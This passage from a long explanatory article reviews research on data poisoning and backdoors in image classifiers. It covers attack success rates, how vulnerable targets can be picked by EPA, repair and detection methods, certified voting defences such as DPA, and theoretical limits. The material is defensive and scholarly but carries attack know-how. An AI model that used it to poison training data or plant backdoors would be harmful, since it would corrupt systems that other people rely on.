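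The original experiment used a small training set, which probably made it easier for one picture to move the decision boundary. Han and colleagues followed a benchmark that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues published in 2021 in *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* The benchmark tests different attacks under the same conditions, so an attack cannot appear strong merely because its inventors chose a favourable set-up.

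An attacker who does not know the victim's network has to design the poisons on a substitute. Xu and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that this severely reduces the attack's success, and earlier tests of gradient matching also found that poisons transferred poorly between dissimilar networks. Even simple backdoors can fail. When Tran and colleagues switched to a different network design, poisons equal to 5% of a class were often too few to install a backdoor, and they had to use 10%.

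Some attacks are less fragile. Under the benchmark's rules, bullseye polytope still succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on CIFAR-10, and gradient matching in 75% to 100%. Narcissus worked on 91% of test images, although its attacker never saw the victim's training set. The benchmark mainly identifies which attacks depend on a convenient set-up, and developers have to worry about the others.

Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, told Tech Monitor in an interview apparently from late 2023 that modern deep-learning models seem to be "extremely resilient" to poisoning, "for some reason that we don't really understand". He was talking about attackers who corrupt a handful of data points and hope to damage the whole model. He said a targeted approach works best, and gave the example of a backdoor that needs only a very small amount of mislabelled data, with a small watermark as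 the trigger.

Tramèr's remark is therefore little reassurance about targeted poisoning and backdoors. He also said that researchers had tested almost all poisoning attacks only on small models in the laboratory, and that nobody knew how well they would work against much larger ones. He thought nobody had yet shown that poisoning was something to worry about, which is a weaker claim than that researchers had shown it to be harmless.

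### Hard to detect or hard to remove

The more images an attacker poisons, the harder the backdoor is to remove from the finished model, but the easier it is to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that earlier studies underestimated defences by measuring these two properties separately. A real attacker needs a backdoor that is hard both to detect and to remove, because a developer who detects one can examine the model more closely or retrain it, and a developer who detects nothing can still run a repair procedure as a precaution.

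To test this, they developed one method for repairing models and another for detecting backdoors. The repair method first makes a frozen copy of the suspect model. It then trains the original to represent images as differently as possible from the copy, while keeping its answers correct on a small set of trusted images. The trusted images do not contain the trigger, so the model can lose the backdoor without becoming less accurate on them.

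The detection method compares the suspect model with its repaired version. Every image classifier has natural weaknesses, which are patterns that confuse it although nobody planted them. Older detectors such as Neural Cleanse can flag one of these patterns and miss the real trigger. Repair leaves the natural weaknesses in place, so a pattern that affects the suspect model much more than the repaired one is more likely to be a planted trigger.

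Lukas and Kerschbaum tried these defences on six existing backdoor attacks. On CIFAR-10, the repair method needed 500 trusted images, or 1% of the training set. On ImageNet, it needed more than 25,000, or 2.5%. It repaired every model they tested and reduced accuracy by at most two points. They conclude that data poisoning "might be less threatening than previously believed", though they still consider backdoors a significant threat.

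Their results support the view only in part. They are not optimistic about older defences, writing that none had been shown to withstand the existing attacks before their own work. Collecting 25,000 trusted images is also a considerable task. Backdoors in larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove. An attacker who can change the model's weights directly, such as a company that trains the model for the victim, can largely escape the trade-off. The defences were also designed for backdoors. Targeted poisoning has no trigger to search for, and the experiments do not show whether the repair method would help against it.

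### What an average success rate hides

Xu and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose target images at random and report the average success rate, even though some images are far easier to attack than others, as the uneven results for airplane pictures showed. This problem affects claims about both attacks and defences.

They looked for a way to predict which images are vulnerable without running any attacks. Their main measure is how consistently a clean network classifies an image correctly while it is still learning. They trained 100 networks on clean CIFAR-10 data from different random starts and checked each network's answers after each of 40 passes through the data. The share of correct answers is the image's "ergodic prediction accuracy", or EPA:

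$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \frac{c(x)}{M \times N}$$

Here *c*(*x*) is the number of correct answers for image *x*, *M* is the number of networks and *N* is the number of passes. With 100 networks and 40 passes, each image gets 4,000 answers, so an image that the networks classify correctly 3,000 times has an EPA of 0.75. Networks learn images with a high EPA early and rarely get them wrong.

Xu and colleagues then picked, in each class, the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, and ran gradient matching against them 72,000 times. With a budget of 1%, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on low-EPA airplanes and 47% of the time on high-EPA ones. Some individual images differed even more. One car with an EPA of 0.999 was misclassified in 22% of attempts, and another with an EPA of 0.03 in 99%.

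Networks misclassify some of the vulnerable images even without poisoning. In 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, a clean network already assigned the image to the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues left these combinations out when they compared the wrong classes.

A network's final confidence is a poor guide to vulnerability. In one test, networks were more than 99.8% confident about two groups of airplane pictures, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the group with the higher EPA and 91% of the group with the lower EPA. A developer who checks only the finished model could easily mistake the lower-EPA group for safe.

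A larger poisoning budget did not fully make up for a difficult target. On the hardest images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the easiest, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%, or 50 images.

Whether this helps defenders depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs one specific image misclassified, such as a scan of a particular bag, may find it a difficult target, and extra poison may not help much. An attacker who can choose among many images would pick an easy one, so the average success rate would understate the danger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use their measures to find easy targets, but note that attackers could already find them by running many trial attacks.

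The attacker may also be able to choose which wrong answer to aim for. To compare the options, Xu and colleagues calculate how large a single change to a clean network's weights must be to produce each wrong answer. They also calculate a minimum share of poisoned data needed to reach the changed weights. Both numbers were usually lower for the wrong answers that proved easier to produce, but for pictures of horses both were higher.

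Defenders can use the same measures to decide which images need extra protection, such as manual inspection or a comparison of several models' answers. This works only for images the defender already has, not for a photograph that a security camera has yet to take. The predictions can also be wrong. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of high-EPA images and only 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected pattern. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few examples per class to learn properly. EPA is best at identifying extreme cases, and even on CIFAR-10 it correlated only weakly (−0.14) with the success of gradient matching for 200 randomly chosen images from one class.

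The same problem affects tests of defences. Han and colleagues averaged over 20 pairs of base and target images in each setting. A filter that stopped 19 of the 20 attacks might do much worse if the attacker always chose the most vulnerable targets. The tests also did not include an attacker who knew about the filter.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Supporters of this view can also point to the small number of known attacks. In their March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks as "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Besides Microsoft's chatbot Tay, they list two cases. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious emails would get through. In the other, somebody submitted many slightly different samples of a ransomware family through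 a virus-sharing platform, causing the VirusTotal service to misclassify that ransomware.

None of the three cases involved an image classifier or subtly altered pixels. All three systems kept learning from new material after release, so the attackers could watch how a system behaved and keep feeding it data. In most image attacks in the research literature, the attacker has to place the poisons before a single round of training and cannot adjust them afterwards.

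Attackers may also have easier options. Tramèr doubted that hackers would repeatedly poison a programming assistant such as Copilot to make it write insecure code, since finding and exploiting existing software weaknesses takes less effort. The same reasoning could apply to image classifiers, where an attacker can often alter the input instead of the training data. Tramèr considered poisoning more likely where it was profitable, for example when website owners want an AI search tool to rank their products higher.

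However, a successful targeted attack may leave no record, because a single misclassified image looks like an ordinary mistake. The known cases could therefore be the clumsy ones, such as a chatbot that insulted people in public. NIST's word "difficult" also fits poorly with the finding that $60 would once have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset. Techniques for tracing an error back to the training images that caused it, which Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics, help only after somebody suspects an attack.

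The lack of known cases is still some evidence that such attacks are rare. If they were common, some would probably have been exposed by an investigation, a leak or an attacker's carelessness. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence that the defences work, because if Tramèr is right that attackers have easier methods, poisoning attacks would be rare whether or not developers used these filters.

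## The view that only proven guarantees count

Some researchers do not accept test results as proof that a defence is robust, because an attacker can always try something that nobody tested.

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) accept that the success of many poisoning attacks depends heavily on the experimental set-up. They still want proofs, because existing attacks succeed in many settings and attackers could develop stronger ones that take the defence into account.

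They want proofs that cover each individual prediction up to a stated amount of poisoning. Some earlier guarantees covered only averages. For example, a 2017 method by Steinhardt and colleagues guaranteed a minimum overall accuracy, assuming that the test pictures resemble the clean training pictures. This is little help against targeted poisoning, which barely affects overall accuracy.

### Separate networks that vote

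Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced what they believed was the first guarantee for individual predictions against an attacker who can add, remove or alter training images in any way. Their method, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), trains many networks and uses each training image in only one of them.

The developer chooses a number of groups, *k*, and assigns every training image to a group with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the image into a number. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values, divide the total by *k* and use the remainder as the group number. The developer then trains *k* separate networks, one on each group. Each network votes on the class of a new picture, and the class with the most votes wins. If classes tie, the one that comes first in the dataset's list wins.

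An image's group must depend only on the image itself. If the developer assigned images to groups in order, one extra image near the start would push all the later ones into different groups, and a single poisoned image could affect every network. With a hash function, the other images stay in their groups. The developer also sorts the images in each group and fixes the random numbers used in training, so an unchanged group always produces exactly the same network.

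Adding or removing one image therefore changes one group, one network and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. After *r* changes, the gap has shrunk by at most 2*r*. The prediction therefore stands if the number of changes is no more than half the original gap, with a small correction for ties:

$$\bar{\rho}(x)=\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

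Here *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of votes for the winning class *c*, and *n*<sub>c′</sub> is the number for a rival class *c′*. The term 𝟙[*c*′ < *c*] equals 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The result, rounded down, is the number of changes guaranteed not to alter the prediction for picture *x*.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture of a cat. Thirty vote "cat", 12 vote "dog", and the other eight choose other classes. At worst, nine insertions or removals close the gap of 18 and produce a tie at 21 votes each. The class listed first wins a tie, so if that is "cat", the prediction is guaranteed to withstand nine changes. If "dog" is listed first, the guarantee covers only eight changes, after which "cat" still leads by at least 22 to 20.

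Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the original and inserts the altered version, possibly into a different group. The prediction in the example is therefore safe against nine new images but only four altered ones. This difference affects comparisons with published attacks, many of which alter images already in the training set.

An attacker who knows the hash function could adjust a poison's pixels to choose its group. This does not break the guarantee, which already assumes that every poison reaches a different network and changes that network's vote in the most harmful way.

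### What DPA can certify

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on CIFAR-10, the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table's fourth column gives the largest number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Networks (*k*) | Changes certified for half the test images | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one network |
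|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | – | 44.5% | 23.2% |

This method works unusually well on digits. With 3,000 groups, each network learns from only about 20 digits and gets half of the test images wrong, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to classify, and on CIFAR-10 even groups of 1,000 images are too small to train a good network. Voting recovers only part of the lost accuracy. DPA reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for undefended networks in tests by Han and colleagues, though the two teams trained their networks differently.

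DPA can certify half of the test set against nine changes, or 0.018% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The tests by Han and colleagues allowed 500 existing images to be altered, which counts as 1,000 changes, more than 100 times as many.

A vote among *k* networks can never certify against more than *k*/2 changes to the training data, so protection against many changes requires many networks. But each network then has less data and makes more mistakes, so adding networks does not always increase protection. DPA certified 19% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 changes with 50 networks and 34% with 250, but the larger ensemble was correct on only 56% of images when nobody attacked.

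These figures are calculated as if the attacker could poison the training set separately for each test image. In reality, one set of poisons has to work on every image the attacker wants misclassified. For a single change to the CIFAR-10 training set, Wang and colleagues calculated that DPA with 50 networks certified 67.9% of test images individually and guaranteed at least 68.8% accuracy over the whole test set. The individual figure is the relevant one for targeted poisoning, because the attacker may care about only one image.

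DPA does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, SS-DPA, lets every network learn features from all the training images without their labels, and divides only the labels among the groups. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 392 false labels and kept clean accuracy at 89%. The guarantee holds only if nobody has altered the images, so it does not cover clean-label poisoning.

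### Raising the budget

Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, improves the guarantee by calculating the possible damage more precisely. The developer divides the training set into *k* × *d* small parts and trains *k* × *d* networks, giving each part to *d* of them. Each network still learns from about 1/*k* of the data. A poisoned image now reaches *d* networks instead of one, but together they cast the same share of the votes as that one network did.

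Under DPA, the developer has to assume that each poison moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Finite Aggregation lets the developer check how the *d* networks that a poison would reach currently vote. The attacker gains nothing from any networks that already vote for the runner-up. Changing a vote for a third class can add one to the runner-up but takes none from the winner. The calculation still assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging parts of the dataset, but even then a poison often does less harm than DPA assumes.

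On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, Finite Aggregation raised the share of test images certified against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, with almost the same clean accuracy, but it required 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gains were 3 percentage points on MNIST and almost 5 on traffic signs. When Wang and colleagues applied both formulas to the same 1,600 CIFAR-10 networks, the new formula gave a larger budget for 38% of test images, by an average of only 1.2 changes.

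Run-off Election changes the voting procedure to a two-stage vote, which improves the guarantees of both DPA and Finite Aggregation, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023).

A more effective approach is to train networks that need less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) applied AutoAugment, a ready-made set of random image changes, to the training images. On CIFAR-10, each network needed only about half as many images to reach the same accuracy, so the data could be split into twice as many groups. DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many changes at a similar certified accuracy. On traffic signs, the networks needed between a quarter and a third of the images, and DPA tolerated more than three times as many changes.

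The augmented networks also trained for 600 passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 200, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain. Either way, doubling the CIFAR-10 budget of nine changes gives only 18, or 0.036% of the training set.

Networks also need less data if they do not have to learn their own features. A nearest-neighbour method by Jia and colleagues classifies a picture by comparing it with the training images, using hand-designed features based on the directions of edges. It tolerated many more poisons than ordinary DPA, provided the developer could accept low clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues used the same features inside DPA, its guarantees became similarly strong.

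A developer could take this further by using a feature network that somebody else trained on trusted data. DPA's guarantee would still cover all changes to the developer's own images, because those images would not influence the features. SS-DPA's high accuracy suggests that many small groups of images can then be enough to train the classifiers. But the guarantee would not cover poisons in the feature network's training data, so the developer would have to trust whoever collected that data.

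### DPA on 1.28 million photographs

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small by modern standards, so Wang and Feizi tested DPA on all 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared it with a single network trained on the full dataset. The last column of the table shows the most changes each ensemble could certify for any picture, even if every network gave the same answer.

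| Networks (*k*) | Clean accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | – |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 8 |

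A set of *k* networks can certify a prediction against at most *k*/2 changes. The tie rule lowers this maximum to one change for four networks and seven for 16, unless the winning class is first in the list. At best, 16 networks can certify a prediction against eight changes, or four altered images out of nearly 1.3 million, and accuracy falls from 52.5% to 18.3%.

When Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on ImageNet, they altered about 640 images, which counts as 1,280 changes. To certify a prediction against that many changes, a developer would need at least 2,560 networks that all agree. Each network would have about 500 images to learn 1,000 classes from.

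### Three objections and their replies

The computation needed to train many networks is the least serious objection. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √*k*, where *k* is the number of networks. The computation in most layers depends on the square of the width, so all the small networks together need roughly as much computation as one large one. On ImageNet, DPA took less time to train than the single network.

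Sixteen trained networks took almost six times as long as one to classify the test images, and about eight times as long when they processed fewer images at once. Wang and Feizi expect a smaller slowdown for wider networks and for tasks with fewer classes, because the final layer of an ImageNet classifier is large and does not shrink as quickly as the other layers.

The objection about lost accuracy is harder to answer. Wang and Feizi reply that the loss depends on the task's difficulty. To approximate a task with broader categories, they also counted how often the correct class was among a method's 100 best guesses. The single network succeeded on 97.0% of images, three networks on 92.7% and 16 on 83.2%. They suggest that a developer estimate the largest workable number of groups by training one network on a small part of the data and checking whether its accuracy is acceptable. But this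 advice does not help a developer whose task requires precise answers and who cannot collect more images.

Defenders of DPA answer the complaint about small budgets by arguing that no defence could do much better. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is correct, DPA with the most data-efficient networks comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. DPA's defenders also argue that it often withstands more poison than the proof covers, because changing a network's vote may take more than one poisoned image.

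Wang and Feizi tested the second reply with simple backdoors on ImageNet. They added a black square to randomly chosen training images and relabeled them as the attacker's chosen class. With 32 poisoned images and a square of 16 by 16 pixels, the attack succeeded on 70% of test images against a single network and on 23% against a vote of 16 networks. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded about 97% of the time against the vote. The vote worked much better when the trigger was a single pixel. With 1,281 poisoned images, that attack succeeded 67% of the time against a single network and 0.4% of the time against the vote.

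Dividing the data helps because each group contains fewer poisoned images, although their average share stays the same. A network may memorise a few marked images without learning the trigger as a general rule. Wang and Feizi point out that attackers might be able to design triggers that a network learns from fewer examples. This reply therefore depends on test results against particular attacks, which supporters of proofs consider insufficient evidence.

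Collecting more data does not remove the objection. If the groups stay the same size, a larger dataset allows more networks, and the vote can tolerate more poisoned images, but only in proportion to the size of the dataset. An attacker could once have controlled 40,000 LAION-400M images for $60. Replacing them counts as 80,000 changes, because each replacement is a removal and an addition, so a vote would need at least 160,000 networks to certify a prediction against this attack.

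### Guarantees based on probability

Bagging, a much older technique than DPA, also trains many models on parts of the data and lets them vote. Each model trains on a random sample of the images, so one image may appear in several samples. Jia and colleagues showed that bagging limits how much a small number of poisons can change the vote. Developers cannot train a model on every possible sample, so they train a limited number and estimate the result, which leaves a small chance of error.

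Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. DPA certified more than 46% of test images against 10 poisons and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random samples certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, with an error rate of 0.1%. The random methods allow for a somewhat broader range of attacks, so the comparison is not quite like for like. The random methods' errors accumulate if a service keeps classifying new pictures.

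Randomised smoothing comes from research on evasion. A developer adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the model's most common answer, which a small change to the picture is unlikely to affect. To defend against poisoning, the developer adds the noise to the training data instead. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this by randomly flipping labels. They used only linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the average result without training thousands of models. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 false labels. The method assumes that the images themselves are clean.

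Weber and colleagues added noise to the pixels, so their guarantee covers altered images but not false labels. It holds only if the total size of the alterations across the training set stays below a limit. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest limit Weber and colleagues reported for 13,007 MNIST digits was equivalent to two pixels. Gradient matching changes many pixels in hundreds of images, so it far exceeds that limit.

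Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, also gives a guarantee based on probability. Let *A* and *B* be two training sets that differ in one example. A random training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$P(M(A)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(B)\in S)+\delta$$

A small ε means one example can barely change the probability of any result, such as the model misclassifying the attacker's target. The other number, δ, allows for a small failure probability. Suppose δ is zero, ε is 0.1, and the model would misclassify the target 1% of the time after training on clean data. One altered image can raise that to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 50 altered images, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee offers no useful protection.

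A developer can extend the guarantee to more images by adding more noise, but this lowers the model's accuracy. The guarantee also concerns the probability of an error over random training runs, so the one model the developer trains could still be wrong. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have studied these statistical guarantees only in limited poisoning scenarios.

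### Limits on what training can produce

Sosnin and colleagues wanted a guarantee for a single network trained in roughly the usual way. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), calculates lower and upper limits on the value each of the network's weights could have after training on poisoned data.

The calculation starts with the network's initial weights, which the attacker cannot change. For each batch of images, it computes the range of gradients the clean images could produce, then the range the attacker could add by poisoning up to *n* images. The sum of these ranges limits the next change to each weight, and the calculation repeats until training ends. The final ranges include every network the attacker could have produced, along with many that no attack could produce.

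To certify a prediction, the developer calculates the range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

The calculation is fast because it considers each weight separately. But the poisons that do the most damage to one weight are unlikely to be the worst for all the others, so the calculated ranges are wider than necessary, and they widen further as training continues. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or short training, and tasks with several classes were especially difficult.

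On MNIST with false labels, AGT produced its guarantees in a few seconds, but DPA's were stronger in every comparison. Sosnin and colleagues put DPA's running time for 3,000 networks at about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's timings imply 8 to 14 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the variant, which is still much longer than AGT took.

AGT gave more encouraging results with a pretrained network. Sosnin and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish normal from abnormal retinal scans, but left out one type of abnormality. They then retrained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch showed the missing abnormality, and the attacker could poison some of these new scans.

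If the attacker could change only labels, about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network. If the attacker could instead change each pixel value by slightly more than 0.02, about 500 poisoned scans were enough to lower the guarantee below that level. These are much larger shares of the data than DPA can certify on photographs. But the task had only two classes, the attacker could make only small changes to the pixels, and the pretrained layers had to be free of poison.

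The same network had little guaranteed protection against backdoors, because a backdoor attacker can also alter the picture that the model classifies. Even without poison, a change of 0.009 per pixel to that picture reduced certified accuracy below 50%.

Sosnin and colleagues also applied AGT to a larger network that estimates steering angles from a car's camera images. After pretraining on five videos, they retrained the later layers on a sixth and allowed an attacker to alter some of its labels slightly. They could still calculate an upper limit on the average steering error, but the limit rose as the attacker altered more labels.

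AGT could also strengthen DPA. If AGT showed that one poison could not change a particular network's vote, the attacker would need at least two to change it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining AGT with voting methods but leave this to future research.

### Finding the worst possible attack

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids AGT's overestimates by calculating the damage exactly. They describe the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. Mixed-integer programming can solve such problems even when some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a particular example. The solution gives the most damaging attack and proves that no permitted attack can do more damage.

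This precision takes a lot of computation. An earlier test by the AGT team used 128 data points, a model with ten weights and an attacker who could flip one label. AGT took about two seconds to calculate ranges with a combined width of 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.

In the 2026 experiments, Sosnin and colleagues used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples, none of which were images. On one dataset of 100 points, the program could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only if the attacker could change fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still produced a valid guarantee but could not show that the guarantee was exact.

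The exact method is therefore far from practical for image classifiers. For now, it is mainly useful for showing how much the faster methods overestimate the damage. In all these small experiments, the faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy.

Both AGT and the exact method assume that the developer fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples in advance. They also assume that a poisoned example takes the same place in that order as the one it replaces. The guarantee applies only to that training run, so a developer who retrains with a different order has to repeat the calculation.

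### What a certificate does not promise

A certified prediction can still be wrong. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction "certified stable" if no permitted attack can change it, and "certified correct" if it also matches the true label. DPA with 50 networks misclassified about 30% of CIFAR-10 test images without any attack. If 30 of those networks mistake a cat for a dog and only 12 recognise it, the wrong answer is as well protected as a correct one. Researchers can separate the two cases because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a developer using the model on new pictures usually doesn't have those labels.

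The developer also has to decide how many poisons to expect. The votes come from networks trained on the data the developer has, which may already contain poisons. A budget of nine means the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data, if the attacker made at most nine changes. The developer cannot tell from the vote whether the attacker made five changes or 500. To estimate that number, the developer needs other evidence, such as records of who supplied the images and how many each person could have contributed.

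Each certificate also applies to only one exact picture. A stop sign with a sticker on it is a different picture from the same sign without one, so the networks vote on it separately, and the budget may be smaller. Wang and Feizi note that DPA's guarantee protects against a backdoor only if the trigger, such as the sticker, would not make networks trained on clean data misclassify the picture.

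## The view that a fully general defence is impossible

Today's certified defences protect classifiers trained on photographs against only a handful of poisoned examples. Researchers may raise that number, but several theoretical results suggest that there are limits no defence can exceed. These results concern different kinds of attacker, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for real image classifiers.

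### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

A filter has to separate patterns an attacker planted from patterns that belong in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Proponents of this view start with filters that treat poisons as outliers. These filters borrow from robust statistics, where statisticians usually know something about the clean data, such as that it follows a bell curve, and can therefore recognise values that do not fit. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

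Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when the researchers added a hat. The hat worked as a trigger, but a photo collection could also contain many cats in hats because people like taking such pictures. An algorithm that has only the pictures and their labels cannot distinguish hats added by an attacker from hats supplied by the cats' owners.

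An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Other researchers found that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes a network more likely to classify it as a deer. Most definitions of a backdoor would cover the tennis ball, although nobody planted it.

This argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof. It is convincing for a detector that has only the training set and must recognise any possible trigger. It is much weaker for a defender who has other information, such as records of who supplied each picture. A person who knows what horses look like can also see that a horse with a red square on it is not a dog.

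Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every existing backdoor defence makes an assumption, whether or not its inventors stated it.

| Type of defence | Assumption | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filters, such as spectral signatures | Poisoned and clean images lie apart in feature space | The attacker makes the poisons blend in |
| Methods that look for a certain kind of trigger | The trigger is small or has a known form | The trigger is something like a hat |
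| Filters based on accuracy | Poisoned images do not help a network classify clean ones | The poisons have correct labels |
| Voting defences, such as DPA | Features found in many images are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy depends on rare features |

The assumption behind DPA differs from the others because DPA's certificates are valid even if the assumption is false. If rare features matter, each of DPA's networks misses many of them, so DPA makes more mistakes and certifies fewer predictions.

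### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

A defender has to assume something, so Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that an attacker could not violate without weakening the attack. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set.

A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its strength is the effect of one more training image that has it. Let *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) be the network's average score for the given label on images with feature φ, when exactly *k* of the training images have that feature. The strength is then

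$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding one more picture of it to the training data may greatly improve the network's answers about that breed. Another picture containing grass changes very little.

A successful backdoor should be strong by this measure. Without any poisoned images, the network does not respond to the trigger as the attacker wants, and with all of them it does, so the score must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature with the same number of images were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

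Because the defender cannot list every possible feature and measure its strength, Khaddaj and colleagues use "datamodels", which predict a network's score on a picture by adding up one number for each image in the training set. These numbers measure how much each training image influences the score on every other image. Images that share a strong feature influence one another heavily, so the defender looks for the group with the greatest mutual influence.

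Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned images if the datamodels are accurate and the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a margin that exceeds the datamodels' error. The proof also assumes that the defender knows how many images contain the trigger and can find the best group exactly. In practice the defender does not know the number and has no fast way to find the group. The working version, which the proof does not cover, tries several group sizes, searches for good groups by swapping images in and out, and removes the images that appear most often in the groups it finds.

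They tested it on eight backdoored versions of CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the networks classified 11% to 76% of triggered test images correctly. After filtering, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, about the same as for ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

A competing filter, which assumes that poisons do not help with clean images, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It did worse in two tests with correctly labelled poisons, and in one of them the network classified only 71% of triggered images correctly. One would expect this weakness given the filter's assumption.

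The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one test, in which 5% of the images were poisoned. The datamodels came from networks trained on random halves of the dataset, and each half contained so many poisoned images that one more made almost no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the backdoor worked very well. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender would have to choose the sample size without that knowledge. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each of the eight tests required training 100,000 networks.

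### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a limit on how much poisoning any defence could withstand, including defences that don't try to detect it. Suppose the best possible learning method needs at least *n* clean images to classify a particular picture reliably. They conjectured that once an attacker makes on the order of *N*/*n* changes to a training set of *N* images, the classifier will do no better than guessing on that picture, whatever the defence.

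For example, CIFAR-10 has *N* = 50,000 training images. If learning to classify a picture requires *n* = 1,000 of them, the limit is about 50 changes, multiplied by a constant that the conjecture does not specify. With 50 poisons in the dataset, a random sample of 1,000 images contains one on average, so any sample large enough to learn from is likely to include a poison.

The limit varies from picture to picture because some pictures are harder to learn than others. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognise than a 6, 8 or 9, so they expect it to withstand more poison.

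The conjecture assumes a powerful attacker who knows the distribution the clean data come from and can both add and remove training images. Altering an image counts as two changes, so a limit of 50 changes allows 25 altered images. Someone who posts pictures online for a developer to collect can add images but usually cannot remove other people's.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in three simplified settings:

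- **Matching groups to labels.** The images already fall into *k* perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of *k* examples. Each group makes up 1/*k* of the data, and poisoning a share of that order is enough to defeat any learner.
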